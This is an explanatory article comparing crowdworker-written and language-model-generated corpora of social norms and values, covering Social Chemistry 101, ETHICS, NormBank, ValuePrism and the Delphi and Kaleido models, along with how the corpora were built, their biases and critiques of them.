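# Norms and Values Written by Crowdworkers and by Language Models: How the Two Kinds of Corpus Compare

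## What is a corpus of norms and values, and who writes it?

A corpus of norms and values is a structured collection of short statements, in everyday language, about how people should behave and what they care about. One entry might read "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Another might be the single word "honesty", attached to a description of somebody telling a lie. Entries have labels, such as an estimate of how many people would agree. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, build these collections because programs now answer people's questions and act on their behalf, and most of what people expect of one another in daily life isn't written in any rulebook.

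Until about 2022, people wrote most of the entries, usually through crowdsourcing. In crowdsourcing, researchers divide a large job into small paid tasks and offer them to many people on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The people who take the tasks, called crowdworkers, each write or label some of the entries, and the researchers pool the results.

Since then, language models have written many of the new entries. A language model is a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers tuned on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Given a written request, or prompt, it produces an answer piece by piece, and the answer can be a norm.

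### What an entry looks like

In a corpus, a situation is a short description of an action or event, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, for which somebody writes norms or values. A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave in a kind of situation.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) records norms as rules of thumb, each a single sentence that joins a judgment ("It is wrong") to an action ("to lie"). For the lie, two candidates are "It is wrong to lie" and "It is wrong to hurt your loved ones". These rules conflict, and neither settles which takes priority. Forbes and colleagues expected such conflicts. In their example of punching a friend who stole from the narrator, under one rule it is wrong to injure people, and under another it is acceptable to want revenge.

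Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, took such situations apart differently. Their corpus, ValuePrism, lists the considerations that bear on an action, and sorts them into three kinds. A value is a good or ideal that people pursue, such as honesty or safety. A duty is an obligation that a person owes to others or to society, whether or not the person feels like meeting it. A right is a claim that a person has against others or against society. None of these contains a verdict on the lie, so each needs a further label, its valence, which records whether the consideration supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. For the lie to the friend, Sorensen and colleagues give these two entries:

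- Value: honesty. Opposes.
- Value: friend's well-being. Supports.

They give economic well-being as an example of a value that is not relevant here. A duty to tell the truth and a right not to be deceived would both count as opposing, like honesty. The third valence, "either", is for considerations that could support or oppose an action. When Sorensen and colleagues entered "driving at the maximum speed of the road" into Kaleido, the model they trained on ValuePrism, it listed efficiency as supporting, safety as opposing, and the right to freedom of movement as either.

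Somebody who thinks that white lies are fine has to reject the sentence "It is wrong to lie" or read an exception into it, but can accept both entries in the list of values and give the friend's well-being more weight.

### What researchers do with it

The first use of such a corpus is to train a model. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi, a system that takes a description of an everyday situation and returns a short judgment, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a compilation of 1.7 million judgments, most of which come from Social Chemistry 101. On examples kept out of training, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) matched them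 60.2% of the time without being shown any examples, and GPT-4 (2023) matched them 79.5% of the time.

That gap somewhat overstates Delphi's advantage. Delphi was trained on more than a million judgments in the same format, and GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% once the researchers put 30 examples into its prompt. Still, Delphi's training carried over to other work, and researchers have used the model to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions and to make dialogue systems safer.

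The second use is testing. The ETHICS benchmark, which *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* introduced in 2021, covers justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality, and scores a model by how well it predicts widespread moral judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that its makers deliberately chose non-divisive everyday scenarios and left out dilemmas such as mercy killing and capital punishment. A high score therefore shows that a model matches people's moral judgments in cases where people largely agree.

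The third use takes more explaining. Early artificial intelligence tried to write intelligence down as formal rules, and the rules broke when they met the variety of real situations. Neural networks cope far better with variety, but what they have learned sits in billions of numbers that nobody can read. Norms and values in plain language can serve as a layer between the two, readable like a rule and flexible like an example. Sorensen and colleagues show how this might work with a simple sum:

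V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

Here a is the action, and v runs over the values, rights and duties that Kaleido lists for it. R is how relevant each one is to the action, V(v | a) is its valence, and the total V(a) is the verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honesty opposes the lie with a relevance of 0.9 and the friend's well-being supports it with a relevance of 0.8. If support counts as +1 and opposition as −1, the total is −0.1, narrowly against the lie. Anyone who disagrees can see which values led to that verdict, and a user can leave honesty out by setting its weight to zero, which changes the total to +0.8.

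This more readable method seems to be less accurate. On the part of the Norm Bank that comes from Social Chemistry 101, Kaleido's sum gave the right verdict 48.2% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common answer (46.7%), while Delphi was right 78.0% of the time. The comparison favors Delphi, which had trained on that data when Kaleido had not. A simple recalibration to the dataset raised Kaleido's accuracy to 63.0%.

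Jiang and colleagues tried another way of combining rules with examples in their 2025 article. Their hybrid system splits an event into parts and collects judgments on the parts from both Delphi and ten general moral principles. It then marks where the judgments contradict each other and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions.

### Four jobs

Each entry requires a person or a program to supply the situation, write the norm or value, label it, and check the result. One project can divide these tasks among different people and programs. A third corpus, *NORMSAGE* (Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues, 2022), used GPT-3 to extract norms from dialogue in television shows and real conversations.

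| Corpus | Supplies the situation | Writes the norm or value | Labels it | Checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101, by Forbes and colleagues | People, in online posts, an advice column and short stories | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers, who could flag a poor rule while labelling |
| ValuePrism, by Sorensen and colleagues | People, in questions typed into the public Delphi demo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers, on a 10% sample |
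| NormSage, by Fung and colleagues | Scriptwriters, and speakers in real conversations | GPT-3 | GPT-3, with a verdict and an explanation | GPT-3 on the candidate norms; crowdworkers rate samples |

"Human" and "generated" are thus two ends of a range. In all three corpora, people supplied the raw material and judged at least some of the output. From the first row to the last, a model does more of the work between those steps, and in NormSage it also does most of the checking.

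The Norm Bank falls somewhere between the two kinds of corpus, although its makers call it crowdsourced. It contains well over a million examples made from the 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101. Jiang and colleagues produced them by turning statements into questions, varying the grammar, and reversing judgments with largely automatic methods. For example, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also yielded "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with a label that rejects it. So although the judgments originate with crowdworkers, many of the sentences do not. ValuePrism, a model-written corpus, is also mixed, since a smaller language model helped to pick its 31,000 situations from 1.3 million written by humans.

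### A record of opinion or a guide to conduct?

"It is wrong to lie" can be read descriptively, as shorthand for "people think it is wrong to lie", which a survey could confirm or refute. It can also be read prescriptively, as an instruction about how to act. The wording does not show which reading is meant, because rules of thumb omit the words "people think", and a model that learns from them will omit them too.

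The makers of these corpora mostly present them as descriptive. Forbes and colleagues say their rules describe social expectations in English-speaking North America, not what is right. Jiang and colleagues released the Norm Bank as a record of particular participants' judgments, without endorsing them.

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that the view that a corpus only describes what people think fails once somebody trains a model on the data. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a corpus might describe a population's views, though they would want its makers to justify it against established methods such as surveys and behavioural experiments. But a model trained on the corpus also judges new cases. They argue that calling an action wrong ranks one state of the world below another, so a system that outputs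 such judgments "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms", whatever its makers intend.

They also argue that it is a category error to treat the average moral judgment as the correct one. At a historical contest to guess the weight of an ox, the mean guess fell very near the true weight, but in their view moral questions have no such measurable answer. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which majorities hold in some parts of Europe and which a model trained on majority opinion could learn. They also object that nobody can argue with the model's verdict, because no particular person is responsible for it in the way a crowdworker is responsible for a judgment.

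Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) made an earlier version of this objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, soon after Delphi's release, and a revision of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* had already replied to it. In the revision, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views country by country since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them. Getting from "most people think so" to "everyone should act so" takes a further argument, and they say that they neither supply one nor endorse using Delphi for human decisions. They concede that people might come to treat such a system as a moral authority. They also observe that someone who believes in objective moral truth could average many judgments like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, but they take no side, which leaves the charge of a category error unanswered.

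The corpus is more like a survey than the model is. A survey report identifies the population and gives the share of respondents behind each answer. Delphi outputs "it's rude" without either piece of information, even for situations that no respondent judged.

In their work on Delphi, Jiang and colleagues also go beyond describing people's judgments. They tested whether Delphi would affirm the rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights for 213 social identities, counted every failure (1.3% of cases) as an error, and trained a second version that made fewer. If they had aimed only to predict what annotators think, a failure that matched the annotators' prejudices would have counted as a success. They acknowledge using prescriptive standards here, which is defensible, but it means that "descriptive" applies to how they gathered the data and not to everything they did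 with it.

*Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi's answers to standard morality questionnaires, despite some inconsistencies, tended to mirror the moral principles associated with its annotators' demographic groups. By 2025 Jiang and colleagues had narrowed their claim to match, describing Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States.

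A generated corpus is weaker as a description of what people value, because its entries don't come from human respondents. GPT-4 wrote the values in ValuePrism and chose their valences. Sorensen and colleagues say they do not assume its output is correct or representative. They also note that Kaleido's relevance score, which the model learned from this data, is closer to predicting what GPT-4 would write than what a person would find relevant. Only human ratings connect such a corpus to people's opinions, and in ValuePrism's main quality check they cover a tenth of the data.

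## How are norms collected from crowdworkers?

Crowdworkers write the norms in a crowdsourced corpus, but researchers choose the situations, specify the form a norm must take and decide which answers to keep. Social Chemistry 101 (2020) is worth examining closely because several later collections reuse its rules or its format.

### From a forum title to a rule of thumb

Forbes and colleagues began with 104,000 situations, most of them a single line. About 30,000 are titles of posts on r/amitheasshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Another 32,000 are titles from the Reddit forum r/confessions. The rest are 30,000 sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short stories about everyday events, and 12,000 headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby.

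The researchers used only the titles of the posts and ignored the votes. A worker could therefore see "banning my ex from my Spotify account" without learning what the ex had done. Three workers marked the people mentioned in each situation, so that a rule written later could apply to the narrator, the ex or anyone else involved.

Next, a worker wrote between one and five rules of thumb for the situation, explaining how to behave as one might to a five-year-old. The guidelines came with good and bad examples:

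- A rule needs a judgment and an action. For a husband who wants to buy his dream boat, "Boats are expensive" fails and "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" passes.
- It has to make sense without the situation. "It makes them feel bad" fails, because nobody can tell who "they" are.
- The situation has to inspire it. A rule about pointing at strangers is no use for a story about a wedding invitation.
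- It should be neither too vague nor too specific. For somebody who didn't tip a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague, and a rule that mentions last Tuesday is too specific. The approved version is "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores". Forbes and colleagues call this requirement possibly the hardest to assess.
- Several rules for one situation must express different ideas. Having written that it is irresponsible to avoid one's chores, a worker can't add that it is responsible to do them.

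The workers produced 292,000 rules, or nearly three per situation, with an average length of ten words. About 260,000 of the rules are distinct.

### Twelve labels for one sentence

A worker, usually not the one who wrote the rule, then broke it down along 12 dimensions. For example, one situation in the guidelines is "Not tipping the bartender at the club", for which somebody might write the rule "It's expected that you tip the bartender". The breakdown might then look as follows. The answers in the last column are illustrative, except for "explicitly not", which Forbes and colleagues give for this action.

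| What the worker decides | Possible answers | The bartender |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of rule is it? | Morality, social norm, advice, "it is what it is" | Social norm |
| Which moral foundations fit it? | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity, or none | Fairness |
| Who should heed it? | Anybody in the situation | The narrator |
| How many people probably agree with the rule? | Five bands, from almost nobody to nearly everybody | 75–90% |
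| What is the action? | Free text | Tipping the bartender |
| Whom does the action concern most? | Anybody in the situation | The narrator |
| Is that person doing it? | Five steps, from "explicitly not" to "explicit" | Explicitly not |
| Does one do it, or does it happen to one? | Agency, experience | Agency |
| How does the rule judge the action? | Five steps, from very bad to very good | Expected / OK |
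| How many people probably agree with that judgment? | The same five bands | 75–90% |
| Is the action legal where the worker lives? | Illegal, tolerated, legal | Legal |
| How much cultural pressure does the worker feel? | Five steps, from strongly against to strongly for | Pressure for |

The moral foundations come from a theory in social psychology that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, such as preventing harm (care) and respecting legitimate authority.

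Two of these labels are easy to misread. The judgment label records what the rule implies, even if the worker disagrees with it. Workers could show disagreement only by giving a low estimate of how many people agree with the rule. That estimate is a guess about other people's opinions, not a poll, and most rules have only one person's guess, since there are 365,000 breakdowns for 292,000 rules.

### The workers and their disagreements

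The 137 workers had to pass a paid qualification that included a quiz on the guidelines, then work in a small trial pool where the researchers read every rule. The researchers continued to make spot checks after that. Forbes and colleagues do not give an hourly pay rate. Of the workers, 55% were women, 89% identified as white, 44% had a bachelor's degree, and 94% had spent ten years or more in the United States, which limits whose views they can represent.

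Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules, then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a worker's background shifted the labels when the others stayed fixed. Women, people in more urban areas, people in larger households and people in Democratic-voting states tended to expect more agreement with a judgment. The effects were small. The largest coefficient was 0.104, for gender, on labels with five steps. Only the politics of the worker's state had a measurable effect on the labels for cultural pressure (0.023), and only education had one on the labels for the judgment of the action (0.025).

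These results don't show that the workers mostly agreed about morals. The instructions told them to copy the rule's own judgment, so that label could show little moral disagreement. The regression measures only whether groups differ on average, and fifty people can divide evenly over a rule without dividing by gender or schooling. Forbes and colleagues report no overall measure of agreement for the 400 rules.

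### Other ways of asking

Other projects gave workers quite different jobs, and the designs differ most in what happens when people disagree.

*Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* describes how crowdworkers wrote examples for the ETHICS benchmark, which excludes those that workers disagreed about. For the commonsense part, a worker wrote one short scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and a second, similarly worded, in which the narrator doesn't. For the part on duties, workers wrote reasonable and unreasonable excuses for refusing a request. For example, it is reasonable to refuse to walk someone's dog because it had a walk half an hour ago, but not because the neighbors don't walk theirs. For the part on well-being, workers ranked pairs of scenarios by how pleasant a typical American would find them.

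Other workers then labelled everything again. In the parts on justice, duties and commonsense morality, the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four out of five people agreed on its label. The benchmark also has 11,000 longer cases from r/amitheasshole. For these, the researchers did use the votes, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

The original workers came from the United States, Canada and Britain. When ten workers in India labelled each of the short commonsense test cases, their majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect that many of the mismatches come from idioms and misunderstandings. This agreement is limited evidence of shared values across cultures, because the researchers had already removed the scenarios that divided the original workers.

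For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) took norms from Social Chemistry 101 and left out the controversial ones to avoid disagreement. Each worker chose one of three norms and wrote a short branching story about it, with a situation, a person's goal, a moral and an immoral way to reach it, and the consequences of each. In the story for "It's good to rescue an animal", Jan wants a dog. She either adopts one from a shelter and saves its life, or buys a puppy from a puppy mill and furthers the mistreatment of animals. Workers earned more than $15 an hour on average, and 12,000 of about 14,000 stories passed a final check.

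The workers had to describe actions without morally charged words such as "steal", so that a model could not tell good from bad by vocabulary alone. This only partly worked, since a classifier given only the action still labelled 79% to 84% of actions correctly, depending on the test. When it was also given the norm, the context and the consequence, it reached 99%, because workers tended to give good deeds happy endings and bad deeds unhappy ones. Emelin and colleagues say that this is arguably how things mostly go in reality. They may be right, but a model trained on these stories may learn that doing right leads to good outcomes, which no worker set out to claim.

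Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, left competing rules in the data. They took questions from another Reddit forum, r/AskReddit, kept those with moral and opinionated vocabulary, and fed them to three chatbots (BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo). After more filtering, three workers independently wrote one rule of thumb each about the chatbot's reply in each exchange. When a chatbot claimed to smoke marijuana to relax, the rules included "Breaking the law is wrong" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs". The corpus has 99,000 distinct rules for 38,000 exchanges. Workers also wrote a better answer to the question that was either neutral or consistent with their rule.

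As in Social Chemistry 101, workers estimated how many people would agree with each rule, this time worldwide. New raters later labelled the rules without seeing the exchanges. Their answers correlated with the recorded labels at only 0.30 for the seriousness of breaking a rule and 0.17 for worldwide agreement, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The agreement estimates in Social Chemistry 101 require a similar guess, so they deserve caution too.

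*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) has the most unusual design. It treats disagreement as a sign of missing context. GPT-3 (the 2022 version, text-davinci-002) listed the roles people play in settings such as a restaurant or a bus, and the things they might do there. Workers then supplied the circumstances under which each behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected, mostly by choosing from menus, though they could add their own. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist or a patient checking in, but not from a patient in the chair. The resulting corpus contains 155,000 norms.

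NormBank's crowdworkers received a median of $30 an hour, including a bonus for every circumstance they added. Ziems and colleagues say the bonus encouraged expressive and creative answers. It also rewarded workers for adding irrelevant circumstances, and raters found only about 82% of the circumstances relevant. The raters judged 55% of the situations in NormBank correct overall. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), given a few examples, reached 61.1% on the same measure, though its situations were more conventional.

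A good entry can get a low score. One worker wrote that honoring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians on Cambodian New Year, and another, who probably didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. A majority vote favors the norms that most raters know.

### Pooling the collections

Jiang and colleagues built the Commonsense Norm Bank (2021), Delphi's training data, by combining crowdworkers' judgments from Social Chemistry 101, the commonsense part of ETHICS, Moral Stories and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which covers prejudices such as racism and sexism. Ziems and colleagues, in their paper on the Moral Integrity Corpus, also list Scruples, a collection of conflicts from r/amitheasshole, as a source for the Norm Bank.

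Some of these five corpora draw on others, so they aren't independent samples of moral opinion. The norms in Moral Stories come from Social Chemistry 101, which took its r/amitheasshole titles from the data behind Scruples. A rule that a worker wrote in response to one forum title can therefore appear twice, once as a rule in Social Chemistry 101 and again as the premise of a story in Moral Stories.

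The judgments also don't mean quite the same thing across datasets. An ETHICS scenario counts as wrong after at least four of five people confirmed it, whereas one worker was enough to put a judgment into Social Chemistry 101. Talat and colleagues argued in a 2021 critique that a model trained on the Norm Bank can at best mimic the population that supplied the judgments. That population is hard to identify when the data are pooled, since each dataset had its own workers, instructions and filter.

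### Weaknesses of the method

Instructions shape the norms crowdworkers write by defining what counts as an answer. Social Chemistry 101 requires a judgment in every rule, so a health tip and a serious criticism can take the same form. For example, the corpus contains both "It's bad to smoke" and "It is bad to expose others to second hand smoke." Only the first could be read as simple advice, but a model trained on the sentences alone gets the same word, "bad", for both. The additional labels can distinguish the two if users of the corpus keep them.

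Some projects also use earlier corpora to guide their workers. Workers on the Moral Integrity Corpus could search Social Chemistry 101 for example rules while they wrote. Similarities between the rules in the two collections are therefore weak evidence that people independently think in such rules. These projects changed the situations and the instructions at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much any particular instruction matters.

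The situations are also skewed. Reddit supplied about 60% of those in Social Chemistry 101 and all the questions in the Moral Integrity Corpus, and Ziems and colleagues note that its users are disproportionately young or middle-aged men. People post on r/amitheasshole because they have come into conflict with someone, so a corpus built on such a forum will have plenty about weddings and former partners but less about norms that nearly everyone follows without complaint. The sentences from ROCStories partly make up for this. One of them, about a group who weren't sure of something and asked their friends, led to the rule that it's good to give your friend advice when they ask for it.

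Rules learned from one kind of material may also fit another kind poorly. Ziems and colleagues used a GPT-2 model (2019) trained on Social Chemistry 101 to write rules for chatbot exchanges. Raters found 64% of its rules well-formed, compared with 82% to 89% for GPT-2 models trained on the exchanges themselves. Differences in format may explain part of the gap, since the first model's outputs were more than three times as long.

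Another limitation is the small workforce. If the 137 workers on Social Chemistry 101 had shared the writing equally, each would have written more than 2,100 rules. Forbes and colleagues don't report the actual shares, but they were probably unequal, so a few people's habits of thought and phrasing could shape much of the corpus. The usual test of a model would not reveal this, because Forbes and colleagues split the training and test data by situation, not by worker. A model can therefore do well on the test partly by having learned how these particular people write.

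The 186 workers who annotated the Moral Integrity Corpus averaged about 600 annotations each, and Ziems and colleagues recorded their politics. Conservative-leaning workers made up 25% of the group and wrote 22% of the annotations, so the most productive workers did not shift the corpus much further left than the group itself.

Finally, norms go out of date. NormBank's workers described life in the United States in 2022, and Ziems and colleagues say they have no data on how quickly its norms will become unreliable. In 2020, Forbes and colleagues published "It's good to shake hands with your opponent even if you lost" as an example of a social norm. Health authorities in many countries were telling people not to shake hands that year.

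In the earlier paper on chatbots, Ziems and colleagues argue that in such changes the weight people give to each consideration may shift, but the considerations themselves should last. A judgment about marijuana, for example, will still involve harm, personal freedom and the law. The handshake fits this account, since courtesy and health mattered both before and during the pandemic. But a rule of thumb states a judgment, and the judgment about handshakes did change.

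## How does a language model generate a corpus of values?

GPT-4 wrote the 218,000 entries in ValuePrism between May and July 2023, about seven for each of 31,000 situations. The crowdworkers on Social Chemistry 101 had written nearly three per situation. Like the crowdworkers' entries, the model's depend heavily on which situations the researchers supply and what they ask for.

### From demo queries to situations

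The situations come from 1.3 million queries to the public Delphi demo, whose visitors had agreed to let researchers record what they typed. Sorensen and colleagues used Flan-T5 (2022), a smaller language model, to remove queries that were not actions or were unrelated to morality, and removed questions by matching keywords.

A disproportionate number of the queries were toxic or sexually explicit, so the researchers drew 95% of their situations from the milder queries and 5% from the rest. To measure the effect on variety, they divided the number of distinct word sequences by the size of the dataset. The ratio rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for two-word sequences and from 0.54 to 0.67 for three-word sequences, so the explicit queries were evidently repetitive.

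The situations that remain still reflect what people type into a machine that judges morals. When Sorensen and colleagues grouped similar situations, the largest group had 732 members, all about stealing bread to relieve hunger. The next largest, about giving to charity, had 81. The top ten also include killing or saving mosquitoes, killing bears, and the trolley problem, a philosophers' dilemma about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Another 62 situations are about lying to friends, often to spare their feelings. Unlike the forum posters behind much of Social Chemistry 101, many visitors to the Delphi demo probably had no conflict to describe and just wanted to see how it would answer entries such as "Killing a potato to save a frog".

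### The prompt

With every situation, GPT-4 received the same definitions of values, rights and duties, and the same instruction to "generate any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", including ones that conflict. Each entry needed a valence and an explanation of one to three sentences. If one of these categories did not apply, GPT-4 was to write "N/A", as it did under rights for calling your dad on his birthday.

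The instructions included a blank template for the answer but no worked examples. Forbes and colleagues had given their crowdworkers pages of good and bad rules to study, whereas GPT-4 had only the definitions and whatever it had picked up in training about how people discuss values. For "Gifting a bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf", this was enough to produce these entries, among others:

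- Value: generosity. Supports.
- Value: inclusivity. Either, because a speaker may not benefit deaf students.
- Value: empathy. Opposes, because thinking about the students' needs could lead the giver to reconsider.
- Duty to use resources wisely. Opposes.

The situation doesn't mention that deaf students may have little use for a speaker. GPT-4 supplied that itself.

Asking for "any and all" values can also produce far-fetched ones. For tipping a landlord, GPT-4 listed a duty of gratitude, which only 8% of people in a later survey agreed with. Sorensen and colleagues compare this danger to false balance in journalism, where a reporter presents two sides even though no reasonable person holds one of them. They checked for it in Kaleido, the model they trained on ValuePrism, by entering ten plainly good actions and ten plainly bad ones, such as genocide. Kaleido produced nothing in favor of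 the bad actions or against the good ones. They call this limited evidence, and we can infer little from it about milder cases like tipping a landlord.

The researchers used a model for practical reasons. They found that they could write more accurate lists than GPT-4, but that GPT-4's lists were often broader. Paying crowdworkers to write lists on this scale would have cost too much, because thinking of every relevant consideration is hard work.

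A program then split GPT-4's text into 97,700 values, 71,600 duties and 49,000 rights. Sorensen and colleagues describe no step that removed poor entries. The crowdworkers checked the quality of a sample, but their check was not used to filter the rest.

### Symbolic knowledge distillation

ValuePrism follows a method that West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*. In ordinary distillation, a small student model learns to imitate the probabilities that a large teacher model gives to each possible answer. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

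H(Pt, Ps) = −Σ Pt(y) × log Ps(y)

Here y is a possible answer, and Pt(y) and Ps(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to it. For a fixed teacher, the quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

This works when there are few possible answers, but if the answer can be any sentence, there are too many to add up a term for each. West and colleagues therefore had the teacher write a large amount of text and trained the student to find that text probable. With enough text, this amounts to minimizing the same quantity without needing the teacher's probabilities, which they did not have for GPT-3.

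It also leaves behind a corpus that people can read, which is why they call the method symbolic: the knowledge passes from teacher to student as text. People can judge the text before the student learns from it. West and colleagues used this to add a critic, a classifier that accepts or rejects each entry:

P(x) ∝ Pt(x | p) × A(x)

The researchers delete every entry that the critic rejects. The chance that an entry x reaches the student is therefore proportional to the chance that the teacher writes x in response to the prompt p, multiplied by A(x), which is 1 if the critic accepts x and 0 if it doesn't.

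The researchers tested the method on everyday causes and effects. Using 100 human-written events as examples, GPT-3 (2020) wrote 165,000 events, such as "X starts running". For each event, it then wrote ten continuations of each of seven types, including what happens next ("X gets in shape") and what X needed beforehand. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 6.5 million statements. Human raters accepted 78.5% of a sample, compared with 86.8% for ATOMIC, the human-written corpus that the new one was modeled on.

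To train the critic, West and colleagues collected human judgments on 10,000 of the statements. The critic learned to reject statements that are badly worded or make no sense, such as that X cannot find his shirt and is therefore wearing one. Discarding the worst fifth raised the acceptance rate to 88.4%, which is higher than the rate for the human-written corpus. The strictest setting left 2.5 million statements, of which raters accepted 96.4%.

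The student was GPT-2 XL (2019), a model about a hundred times smaller than GPT-3. West and colleagues trained copies of it on different corpora and had people rate the continuations that each copy wrote for new events:

| Model | Trained on | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, the teacher | General text, with examples in the prompt | 73.3% |
| Student | All 6.5 million statements | 78.4% |
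| Student | The human-written corpus | 81.5% |
| Student | The 2.5 million statements left by the strictest filter | 87.5% |

The student model did better when trained on fewer, cleaner statements, and it outperformed the version trained on human writing only with the filter.

ValuePrism also filters entries differently from the earlier project it was modeled on. That project used a critic trained on 10,000 human judgments. Sorensen and colleagues left GPT-4's entries as they were and built the selection step into Kaleido, which they trained on GPT-4's own output.

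### Training the student on four tasks

Kaleido learns four tasks. For the lie that protects a friend's feelings, they look like this:

| Task | What Kaleido receives | What it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The lie | An entry, such as "Value: Honesty" |
| Relevance | The lie and "economic well-being" | No |
| Valence | The lie and "honesty" | Opposes |
| Explanation | The lie and "honesty" | Why somebody who values honesty might tell the truth anyway |

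The main version has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and started as a copy of Flan-T5. Sorensen and colleagues trained it on 874,000 examples, which took 19 hours on two specialized processors. They also trained versions ranging from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Training on one task usually improved performance on the others. A model trained only on valence matched GPT-4's labels 77.2% of the time, compared with 80.8% for one trained on all four tasks.

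For generation, valence and explanation, the correct answers come directly from GPT-4. Relevance was harder because GPT-4 had listed only what was relevant to each situation. The researchers therefore took negative examples from the values listed for other situations. Punctuality, for example, became a negative example for "Making dinner that I like but nobody else does".

Most borrowed values will be irrelevant to the new situation, but some won't be. Suppose GPT-4 listed honesty and kindness for a certain lie but left out trust. If trust is then borrowed from another situation, Kaleido is trained to treat it as irrelevant to that lie. On situations outside its training data, the 3-billion-parameter version of Kaleido distinguished GPT-4's own entries from borrowed ones 88.4% of the time, but its relevance scores correlated at only 0.30 with the share of people who found a value relevant.

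Kaleido's scores change with context. When Sorensen and colleagues entered "Leticia kisses Marco", Kaleido rated consent as relevant and as something that could support or oppose the kiss. When they added that Marco doesn't agree, it rated consent as opposing the kiss. When they instead said that Marco was sick, it rated health, which had hardly been relevant before, as relevant and opposing the kiss.

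### A hundred candidates and two filters

To produce a list for a new situation, Sorensen and colleagues built a larger system around the model. It works in five steps:

1. Kaleido generates its 100 most probable entries.
2. It scores each one for relevance, and the system sorts them from highest to lowest.
3. Going down the list, the system drops every entry that scores below a threshold. Values, rights and duties have separate thresholds.
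4. It also drops near-duplicates, meaning entries that share too many words with an entry of the same kind higher up, or come too close to it in meaning.
5. Kaleido adds a valence and an explanation to each entry that is left.

Changing the thresholds makes the lists longer or shorter. The researchers set aside some situations and chose as standard the thresholds whose lists best matched the wording of GPT-4's lists for those situations. The candidates, the relevance scores and the thresholds thus all derive from GPT-4's choices.

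A typical error in step 5 is a contradiction between the valence and the explanation, which can happen because Kaleido produces them independently. For the situation "someone cuts me off. i honk ten times", Kaleido listed respect for others and gave the implausible explanation that honking may show respect by expressing concern for people's well-being. It then sensibly marked respect for others as opposing the honking. In another example, Kaleido explained that gambling with your boss may show loyalty, but marked loyalty as opposing it.

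Kaleido can also overlook the main problem in a situation. For "Showing my blind child a picture", it listed inclusivity, education and creativity, marked them all as supporting the action, and explained that a picture lets the child "view the world through new eyes". One duty, to respect the child's abilities, mentions the child's visual limitations, but Kaleido marked it as "either". GPT-4's entries on the speaker for the deaf school handled a similar problem much better.

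### What the filters add

Sorensen and colleagues compared the system with GPT-4 by showing crowdworkers a list from each for the same situation. The crowdworkers chose which list they preferred overall, which was more complete and which was more accurate. Two people judged each of 200 situations. The percentages below show how often each system beat GPT-4, so 50% means the two did equally well.

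| System | Preferred overall | More complete | More accurate | Entries per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido 3B, full system | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 8.2 |
| Without the relevance filter | 51.9% | 81.4% | 64.3% | 11.2 |
| Without removal of near-duplicates | 50.0% | 60.5% | 52.9% | 8.2 |
| Set to give longer lists | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% | 11.1 |
| Set to give shorter lists | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% | 5.0 |
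| 3B model writing the whole list at once | 42.5% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 6.8 |
| Kaleido 11B, full system | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 7.0 |

The 3.6-point difference between the systems with and without the relevance filter (55.5% and 51.9%) doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because removing the filter also makes the lists longer, and the raters liked long lists. Turning the filter off even raised the accuracy score from 58.9% to 64.3%, although it only let in entries that Kaleido considered less relevant. Short lists lost badly on accuracy, even though the raters were asked which list had fewer mistakes or a higher fraction of relevant entries, a question that doesn't put short lists at a disadvantage. The raters seem to have treated length as a general sign of quality. Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same preference.

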